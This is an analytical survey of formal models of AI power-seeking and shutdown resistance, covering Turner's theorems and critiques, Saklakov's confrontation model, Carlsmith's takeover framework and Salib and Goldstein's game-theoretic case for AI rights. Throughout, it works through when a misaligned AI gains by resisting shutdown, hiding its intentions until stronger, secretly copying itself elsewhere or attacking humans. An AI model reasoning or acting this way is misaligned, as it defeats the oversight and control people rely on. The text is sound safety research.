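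None of this is true by definition. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one path leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Two thirds of reward functions still favour the less powerful state, because going through the more powerful one is usually a detour. Turner and colleagues also point out that the definition can overstate an agent's power. For example, some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which policy that is.

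### Dreamland

The figure of one fifth depends on how the modeller lists the states. Suppose each of the three rooms has ten spots where the robot could stand for good, and the modeller lists each spot as a separate state. Shutdown now has 31 alternatives, and only 1 arrangement in 32 favours it, although the robot and the building haven't changed. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, similarly observes in an informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that the chance that shutdown is best approaches zero as the modeller adds final states.

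Thorstad uses this to reach the opposite conclusion, by replacing the off switch with a door to Dreamland, a large network of states in which the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The robot can move from any dream to any other in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has 20 states, and the hall and three rooms are still available, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 20 cases out of 24. The reasoning meant to show that most agents would resist shutdown would therefore also show that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

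Thorstad calls this objection threat durability, because a danger that engineers can remove so easily isn't a lasting one. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about it. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, so twenty would be no more attractive than one. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means that we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

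The reply is probably right about real agents, and it exposes something odd about how the theorem counts goals. If a robot values all 20 dreams equally, nearly every reshuffling of its rewards gives some dream the value that a room had. The theorem counts each of these reshufflings as a separate goal with the same weight as the original. Goals that treat similar states alike are therefore rare in the count, although designers would normally want them.

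The theorem's defenders could also count what an agent can bring about in the outside world instead of counting states. A robot that is off can't affect the outside world, and neither can one shut away in Dreamland counting sheep, so a robot with goals about the outside world has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid the off switch. I therefore doubt that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. The example still shows that the closed-world assumption is a driving assumption of the original count, because changing the list of states reverses the result even when the agent is just as rational and patient.

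### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad's next objection, premise shifting, would apply even if everyone agreed on the list. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about seeking enough power to disempower humanity, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Avoiding shutdown matters later in the argument because it helps explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try to do so.

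Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. But they don't prove this, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers others. The robot in the hall has power 4/5 whether or not anyone else is in the building. An agent with a lot of power in this sense is well placed to achieve its goals, which, as Thorstad points out, might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

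This gap is hard to fill with the same kind of model. John Wentworth, reviewing Turner's informal account, objected that the model treats the whole world as a single undivided state, which makes it difficult to describe resources, agents competing for them, or parts of the world that an agent doesn't care about. Turner agreed. Wentworth's alternative starts from strategy games, in which players can create or destroy almost anything given enough time, so little matters in the long run except a few resource counts. Agents that want to affect distant events will then compete for the same few resources. This looks more like the takeover argument, but Wentworth offers it as a sketch of a better model, not a theorem.

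An older result, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, does include resources. It models an agent that divides them among separate regions of the world. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that the model has particular rules for how each region changes and how the resources spent in one period generate new ones in the next. Turner summarises the 2016 paper as concluding that the vast majority of utility functions give the agent a reason to exert a lot of control over the future, provided that those functions depend on resources. Turner calls that condition a big assumption.

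In a model like this, an agent that gives no weight to what happens in the region where people live has a reason to use that region's resources elsewhere. Taking those resources is much closer to a takeover than a robot avoiding its off switch is. But the conclusion depends on the modeller's rules about resources and on how little the agent values what happens to people.

Whether an agent takes power also depends on how much it would sacrifice for it. Suppose an AI values sharing the world's resources with people at 120 and taking all of them at 150, but assigns −100 to disempowering humanity. It would gain 30 and lose 100 by taking everything, so it shares, even though more resources would help with its other goals. It would take everything if it assigned only −10 to disempowerment, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or if it valued having all the resources at 300, an example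 of what he calls rapid swamping. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

### Which goals would training produce?

Thorstad's third objection is the "motivational inertness" of reshuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, and other arrangements of those values don't affect what it does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most arrangements favour some crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, the fact that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of how an AI will behave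 unless its training might easily have produced those other arrangements.

Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the informal account, Turner asks readers to imagine learning that typing random strings will usually blow up their computer and kill them. They wouldn't start typing a thesis merely because it isn't random; they would first want to know what causes the explosion. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a thesis is to cause an explosion.

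*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorem beyond perfectly optimal agents. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are a ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six arrangements lead a maximising agent to the ghost and four lead it to fruit. More generally, suppose we can convert each setting that leads to outcome A into n different settings that lead to B, without producing the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

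This applies to a wide range of procedures, including one that picks an outcome at random. A robot that chose at random among our five places would avoid shutdown four times out of five without wanting anything. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore holds without the motivated-agent assumption, which also means that a "tendency to seek power" in their sense is no evidence of a motive.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. For example, the learning algorithm DQN couldn't get out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward could have redirected it to the other rooms. A newer algorithm, Go-Explore, was much better at exploring, so they expect changes of reward to redirect it more easily. Developers want methods they can direct at many tasks, but they can also direct such methods towards safe outcomes,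 so retargetability alone doesn't make a dangerous result likely. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results aren't worrying if the AI shares human interests.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses training directly. It assumes that the agent has learned a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's experience as goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

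Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down. Training never reached any of the states it could go to from there, so shuffling the rewards for those states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training, and the swapping argument still works. If a sufficiently patient agent could return indefinitely to any of n different states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With four such states, that is four fifths, as in the original count. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because training rules out many goals but the tendency to avoid shutdown remains among the rest.

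The answer depends on some strong assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list, including that rewards are never negative. In their model, an agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but can collect rewards for ever if it stays on. If the five rewards in our example ran from −5 to −1, the robot would lose at least 1 in every period it stayed on, but at most 5 in total by shutting down. A robot with γ above 0.8 would then shut down under all 120 arrangements. Turner and colleagues' count doesn't have this problem, because in their model an agent that is off keeps receiving the off state's reward.

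Another assumption is that nothing the agent can reach in the new situation came up in training. Thorstad argues that this sort of failure becomes rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that the standard examples come from very simple agents. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject can already explain why it would be silly to collect keys and leave the treasure chests locked, as one simple agent did. But a model could describe what people want without pursuing it, and a takeover would be unlike anything in training.

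*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that training would reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. An AI that behaves well to hide a misaligned goal and avoid penalties earns a high reward, which strengthens the misaligned goal. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. But the argument starts with an AI that already has a broad misaligned goal and understands its own training, so it explains how such a goal could survive training better than it explains how the goal arises.

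Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and replies that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an agent's history. But Carlsmith accepts that it may not be very hard to train AI systems out of unintended power-seeking if developers try, an effort that had no counterpart in human evolution. How hard it is depends on training methods, so we can't find out by counting the goals that favour seeking power.

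Turner's view has changed a lot. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes the theorems, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the informal account calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote there that the account gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In practice, reward changes a network during training, and the resulting network need not be trying to get reward, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained systems might have.

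### Random goals without a Markov decision process

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, drops the Markov decision process and asks what decision theory implies about an agent whose desires are random. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but doesn't think it leads to disempowering people. A world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

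Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default. In Tarsney's model, an agent maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree, which branches at each choice and chance event and ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent's goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, any set of goals is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

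If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because an agent that survives could do nothing and so (with a little idealisation) get whatever would have happened if it had died, but it can also do other things.

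Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that the first results are elementary but thinks they contain an important truth. Their main limitation is that many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6, while an agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, where it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents will choose in all such cases.

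The ranking problem largely disappears if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they expected to do very well without it or seeking it had serious downsides. Tarsney's results predict much less in a world with many strong agents, where none has a realistic chance of such power and seeking it is risky. So the theorem is most useful to people who already believe that an AI could take over.

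An agent can have near-absolute power without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is likely between humans and a misaligned AI. But whether they conflict in this way depends on the AI's goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

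### What each theorem establishes

| Result | What it proves | Assumptions it needs | What is missing between this and takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, on power | States with more options let an agent achieve more on average | Closed world and fixed rules. It makes no prediction about behaviour, so it needs no motive | Any reason for an agent to use its options against people |
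| Turner and colleagues, on optimal policies | Most arrangements of rewards favour keeping options open, and very patient agents tend to avoid shutdown | All three. The list of states determines the count | Proof that patient agents take resources from others, and evidence that real goals resemble typical arrangements |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Most settings of a retargetable procedure lead to the larger set of outcomes | A fixed set of settings and outcomes, but no motive | Evidence that developers will choose typical settings, and that these lead to harm |
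| Krakovna and Kramar | Most goals that fit an agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation | All three, plus a randomly chosen goal and no negative rewards | A reason to go beyond staying on and take control from people |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Most utility functions that depend on resources favour extensive control over the future | All three, plus particular rules about resources | Evidence that real AI systems will have such goals and that people couldn't stop them |
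| Gallow | Random desires favour leaving less to chance and keeping one's desires | A motivated agent with random desires | A link from these biases to disempowering people, which Gallow doubts |
| Tarsney | Agents with random goals tend to choose more power where positions can be ranked | All three, though the agent's final goals can be almost anything | Evidence that the AI's goals conflict with ours and that near-absolute power is within its reach |

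The rule-bound assumption has received less criticism than the other two, but the shutdown counts depend heavily on it. Our robot avoids being switched off by walking into the hall, which always works and loses it nothing. Nobody follows it or punishes it for trying. An AI that might fail, or that would lose something by resisting, could have a goal that favours staying on and still do better by letting people switch it off.

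## When an AI would gain by resisting shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines when an AI that humans might shut down would do better by seizing control ("confronting" them) than by cooperating. Unlike the theorems that build on Turner's work, its model includes a penalty for resisting shutdown.

### Saklakov's model

The AI receives a reward r in every time step that it operates. While humans control it, they permanently shut it down with probability p in each step, after which it receives nothing. The AI discounts later rewards by γ. In any step, it can confront the humans instead of working. Confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but the AI takes a one-time loss of C. Saklakov calls an AI misaligned if its reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people. For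 such an AI, C covers only practical losses such as damaged equipment.

If the AI cooperates, it earns r now. It survives to the next step with probability 1 − p, so after discounting, the reward there is worth γ(1 − p)r today. The one after it is worth γ²(1 − p)²r, and so on. These add up to

V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If the AI confronts, it pays C now and earns r in every later step:

V(confront) = −C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1 − γ)

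Saklakov calls the second value minus the first the confrontation incentive, Δ. It is positive, and confrontation pays, whenever C is below

C* = γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore fights if C, the penalty for fighting, is less than about 48.75r, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. It does so even though it could expect to run for 100 steps before anyone switched it off.

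Whether the AI chooses confrontation depends as much on its patience, γ, as on the threat of shutdown. If confrontation carries no penalty, the AI chooses it only if γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1%. A larger penalty moves that threshold closer to 1.

Saklakov's formulas support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that, without strong alignment or outside controls, a powerful AI with long-term goals "will default to a confrontational strategy". In one of the paper's own examples, a misaligned and very patient AI (γ = 0.99, p = 0.01) stays cooperative because it faces a penalty of 50r for taking over. Saklakov also states that nearly every misaligned agent has a positive incentive to confront, but takes this from Turner's theorem, which assumes no penalty for avoiding shutdown. The paper's other result about motives, that an aligned AI never confronts,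 is true by construction because the model represents alignment as an enormous penalty for confrontation (C).

### Changing one assumption at a time

Saklakov did not make the calculations below, which put other numbers into the same formulas, with r set to 1.

Suppose a takeover attempt succeeds with probability q, and humans shut the AI down at once if it fails, leaving it with nothing. If making the attempt doesn't reduce the AI's payoff, the attempt is worth 99q, and the AI gains by trying only if q is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. If making the attempt lowers the payoff by 20 whether or not it succeeds, q must be above about 71%.

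If the attempt itself still loses the AI nothing but the risk of shutdown falls to 0.1% per step, cooperating is worth 91 instead of 50, and the AI needs a 92% chance of success to gain by resisting. If the risk is 10% per step, a 9% chance is enough. Humans who often switch off AI systems regardless of how they behave therefore give those systems a reason to resist even when they are likely to fail.

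With γ at 0.9 and p back at 0.01, cooperating is worth 9.17 and a free, guaranteed takeover is worth 9, so the AI never gains by confronting. This is only because the AI gives up one step's reward while it confronts. If it kept collecting reward during that step, the same takeover would be worth 10, and the AI would attempt one if the chance of success was above 92%.

| Case (γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 unless stated) | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover, before costs | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Success chance needed if the attempt is free |
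|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saklakov's example | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 | 51% |
| p = 0.001 | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 | 92% |
| p = 0.1 | 9.17 | 99 | 89.83 | 9% |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 | Never pays | Never pays |
| γ = 0.999 | 90.99 | 999 | 908.01 | 9% |
| Failure costs the AI 50 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 | 67% |
| Reward doubles after takeover | 50.25 | 198 | 147.75 | 25% |
| Reward halves after takeover | 50.25 | 49.5 | Never pays | Never pays |

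Apart from the lost step, the AI needs a success chance of roughly (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + p), so the result depends on how the risk of shutdown compares with the AI's impatience. Saklakov doesn't specify how long a step is, which makes "very far-sighted" hard to interpret. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI needs a 51% chance of success however long a step is. If a step is a day, the AI values a reward a year away at under 3% of one today and has a 97% chance of being shut down within the year. If a step is a year, the AI is patient and unlikely to be shut down in any given year.

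### What the model leaves out

In Saklakov's model, the AI gains nothing from a takeover except safety from shutdown. A real AI might also gain computers, factories and freedom from tasks that don't serve its goal, so the model understates the incentive to confront. If a takeover doubled the AI's reward, it would need only a 25% chance of success to be worth attempting. The AI would have a reason to fight even if humans never switched anything off, because cooperating forever would be worth 100 and a successful takeover 198. But a war could wreck the power stations and chip factories that the AI needs. If that halved its reward, even a takeover that was certain to succeed and carried no other penalty would be slightly worse than cooperating.

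The model also leaves out partial success. An AI might secretly copy itself to another company's computers, which would make shutdown less likely without putting it in charge of anything. If this took one step and cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would gain about 40, over 80% of the gain from a full takeover. Adding such options makes some form of resistance more likely, but it makes an immediate attempt at world takeover less likely because the AI can get most of the safety for much less risk.

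Because C and the chance of success never change, Saklakov's AI either confronts in the first step or never does. But a real AI might become stronger. Suppose its chance of success is 40% now and will be 90% from twenty steps on. Attacking now is worth 39.6 if C is zero, and never attacking is worth 50.3, but cooperating for twenty steps and then attacking is worth 76.2. Including this growth in the model lowers the risk at first and raises it later. MIRI's prediction that a superintelligence would hide its intentions rests on the same reasoning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks the wait could last decades.

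Waiting is risky for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goal, or that developers might replace the model with a better one. Either would be as bad for its present goal as shutdown. If the combined risk is 6% per step instead of 1%, attacking now is still worth 39.6, but waiting twenty steps is worth only 32.1 and never attacking 14.4. The AI then attacks at once, despite a 60% chance of failing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly warns that an AI expecting replacement might act without being sure its plan would work. This could help humans if weak systems make failed attempts that people can learn from. The forum post suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover might still be worse than people at many mental tasks.

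In Saklakov's model, the AI also learns nothing from an attempt to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. If the agent has consistent preferences and no objection to interfering with the button in itself, it will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers the expected outcome of staying on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change that preference. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that hears an urgent request to stop learns that people think something is going wrong.

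For example, suppose the request convinces an AI that staying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster it values at −1,000. Even an escape that is certain to succeed and has no other downside is now worth 99 − 100 = −1, so the AI prefers to be off. This doesn't help with an AI that cares only about its own reward, which is how Saklakov defines misalignment. Thorstad answers that the existence of such an AI needs a separate argument. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an AI that always does what we want, but an AI could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

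### Motives, options and the chance of success

Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* informally covers several of these omissions. It lists what would have to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over, and Carlsmith revised the list in 2025. The AI must be able to plan, its behaviour must actually come from planning, it must stick to its plans, and it must consider plans for gaining power. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period, because an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

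Carlsmith argues that developers will build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. This argument supports most of these conditions, but it gives less support to the long time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and developers have little commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future.

Even an AI that meets all these conditions has to prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words and diagrams, but it can also be written as an inequality. The AI tries to take over if

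q × (A − I) − (1 − q) × F > S

Here q is the chance of success, and A ("ambition") is how much the AI values the world it would control. I ("inhibition") is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take control, such as lying or killing. F is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and S is how satisfied it would be without seizing power. Saklakov's main example sets S to 50.25, A to 99, I to C and q to 1, so F drops out.

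Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she has to live abroad under a false name. To use invented numbers, suppose she values her present life at 30, the money at 100 and failure at −40, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. The expected value of trying is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is less than the 30 for her present life, so she keeps her job. She would steal if her chance of success were above 58%.

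According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure. It can probably also find a route that its inhibitions don't cover, perhaps a deception that falls outside its own definition of lying. A slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom can therefore imagine an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. The plan would be much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would destroy the paperclip.

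The assumption about how easy takeover is therefore matters much more for an AI that has something to lose than for one that places no value on its life under human control. One reader of the framework expects S to be very close to zero, because a misaligned AI's values would hardly overlap with ours. If F were also zero, any chance of success would be enough for the AI to gain by attempting takeover.

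Under this framework, developers might prevent a takeover without making an AI perfectly obedient or perfectly powerless. They could strengthen its inhibitions, make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed and make cooperation more rewarding, much as societies discourage theft both by teaching children that it is wrong and by locking doors. The combination might work even if no single measure would. Carlsmith doubts that these measures would restrain a single AI with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. He finds such an AI disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very quickly, but not inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be helping to guard against it.

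### Trusting or striking first

So far, human behaviour has been represented by a fixed probability, but real people would respond to what they expect the AI to do. Saklakov models this as a game in which the humans and the AI choose at the same time.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust it** | Humans enjoy the AI's benefits, and the AI gets V(cooperate) | Catastrophe for humans, and the AI gets V(confront) |
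| **Humans strike first** | Humans lose the benefits, and the AI gets 0 | A costly conflict for both |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Saklakov's theorem assumes common knowledge, meaning that both sides know each other's incentives, know that the other knows them, and so on. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If Δ is zero or positive, no stable peace exists under the theorem, because humans strike first, expecting the AI to turn on them, and the AI fights because it expects them to strike.

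The zero case is slightly wrong. If an AI gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, peace still meets the definition. In that case, peace breaks down only if the AI attacks when it is indifferent between the two.

A more serious problem is that Δ includes the same shutdown risk p even when humans choose to trust the AI. If trusting it meant never switching it off, p would be 0 and Δ would be −C − r, which is always negative. The only goal of Saklakov's AI is to keep running, so it would then have no reason to fight. The theorem therefore depends on humans being unable or unwilling to promise never to switch the AI off. Even with that promise, an AI that also had the goal of gaining resources might attack them.

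The predicted war also requires that losing a fight be no worse for the AI than accepting shutdown. If the AI would rather accept shutdown, no fixed policy is stable for humans. The AI would exploit them if they always trusted it. If they always struck first, it would submit, but once they knew that, they would have no need to strike. Each side therefore does best by being unpredictable, and the result is sometimes peace.

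The assumption of common knowledge is hard to defend, partly because Saklakov's own paper argues that checking whether a complex AI has a negative Δ may be computationally intractable. Humans might then trust an AI that was planning to attack, which would lead to a surprise takeover of the kind the theorem rules out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

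Uncertainty can also cause a war that neither side wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Baliga and Sjöström proved that even a tiny chance of facing a truly aggressive opponent can make an arms race certain. *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) gives a simpler version of the model. Each of two leaders faces a penalty for attacking, known only to that leader and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain of 0.1, and holding back while the other side attacks brings a loss of 10.

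If the maximum cost of attacking is 9, only one leader in 90 would attack an opponent who was sure to stay peaceful, yet both leaders attack. Those with costs just above 0.1 attack in case their opponent is one of those few. That gives leaders with slightly higher costs a reason to attack, and so on up to the maximum. A negative Δ therefore doesn't guarantee peace if each side has doubts about the other. If the maximum is 20, each leader attacks only about 1% of the time, because half of them would rather suffer an attack than launch one, which stops this process.

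Talks can help even when there is no penalty for lying. Baliga and Sjöström show that if aggressive leaders are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talks in which peace is almost certain. Fairly tough leaders admit to being tough because they strongly want to know what the other side will do. This makes it safer for the remaining leaders to trust each other. Talks work this way only if nearly everyone prefers peace when the opponent is peaceful. An AI with a positive Δ would attack humans who trusted it, so humans could not rely on its reassurances.

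The game also gives each side only two choices. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds a third for the AI, cooperating while it builds an industrial base in space that humans can't switch off. Early on, the AI would need Earth's factories, so it would lose more from a war than Saklakov's fixed C implies. Later, the risk of shutdown would fall towards zero without a fight. Potapov doesn't calculate the effect, but the earlier numbers allow a rough estimate. If the AI became safe from shutdown after fifty steps of cooperation, waiting would be worth about 68, and the AI would need a 69% chance of success, rather than 51%, to prefer an immediate takeover.

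The option of going to space makes fighting less attractive to an AI that mainly fears shutdown. But an independent AI that still wanted Earth's resources could attack later, once humans had lost their power over it. Potapov accepts that this route doesn't make an AI benevolent. The route also requires humans to keep cooperating for decades, which they may be unable to commit to. The AI, in turn, may be unable to prove that it won't use a later chance to take over.

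## Games between humanity and an AI with fixed players and moves

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein use a simpler game than Saklakov's and then ask which laws would change its outcome. The AI in their game is misaligned, can reason about what others will do, and is moderately powerful, meaning it might defeat humanity but could also lose.

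### Attack or ignore

Humanity and the AI each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or ignore the other. Humanity attacks by switching the AI off, retraining it or bringing it under total control, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. A player that attacks does so with full force, because a weakened opponent could regroup and strike back. A player that ignores the other pursues its own projects.

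| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI expects humans to ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If it expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

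Salib and Goldstein trace these incentives to property law. An AI belongs to the company that made it, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather run one that shares 80%. The AI can therefore expect its owner to replace it, and courts and police to back the owner if it resists. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and mainly on the assumption that defeating a peaceful opponent (5,000) is worth more than peace (3,000). If war destroyed so much that victory was worth only 2,500, each side would do better to ignore an opponent that ignored it, and peace would be an equilibrium as well as war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.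 That choice makes the game a good test of remedies, but the payoff table is weak evidence for their claim that war is the default.

### A right to exist and a right to trade

An obvious remedy is to give the AI a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, though humans could still make it work for them all day. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, an AI that obeys exploitative humans gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The humans exploit the AI rather than leave it alone, which would give them 3,000, and the AI obeys rather than go to war, which would give it 1,000.

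This peace is fragile. If the prize for a one-sided attack in the original game had been 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of it would satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring its right, because the right is a gift from them. Kinder humans who left the AI alone would be less safe, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

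Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to let the AI make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. They start with an ordinary sale, in which each side gets 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays, and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so nobody trades. If courts make cheaters pay compensation, cheating leaves each side with 2, and both do better by keeping the contract. In the same way, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

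A contract not to start a war wouldn't work, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. Small contracts can help indirectly by giving each side a reason to keep the other around. Trade can go on indefinitely, so its total gains can exceed the one-time gain from a war. At 3 per trade, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

### How much trade is enough?

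Trade makes peace an equilibrium, but war remains one too, because attacking is still the best reply if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that the much larger gains from cooperation make peace the rational choice, but this depends on how large the gains are. If total trade is worth X, a player does better by trading only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above 1,000/(X − 4,000). This threshold is 99.9% when X is 5,001, 50% when X is 6,000 (which takes 2,000 trades), and 10% when X is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that trust becomes more important when the payoffs are close. They suggest that passing a law on AI rights would itself help, by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

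They ignore discounting because, they say, it would only increase the number of trades required. But with a discount factor of γ per trade, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.999, that is 3,000, so no number of trades can beat a prize of 5,000. Trade can win only if γ is above 0.9994. This takes extraordinary patience if the two sides trade once a year, but not if they trade once a day, when it means valuing a reward a year away at about 80% of the same reward today.

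The model also assumes that an attack replaces everything a player has earned so far with the figures in the table. A real attacker would keep its past earnings, so only future trades would give it a reason to keep the peace. If the winner could also seize what the other side had saved, the prize would grow as trade made both sides richer. After 1,000 trades it might be 8,000, and the players would then have to expect another 2,667 trades for peace to hold. Peace would also fail if the players knew which trade would be the last, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Each side would want to attack shortly before the end, so the other would try to attack before that, and so on back to the start.

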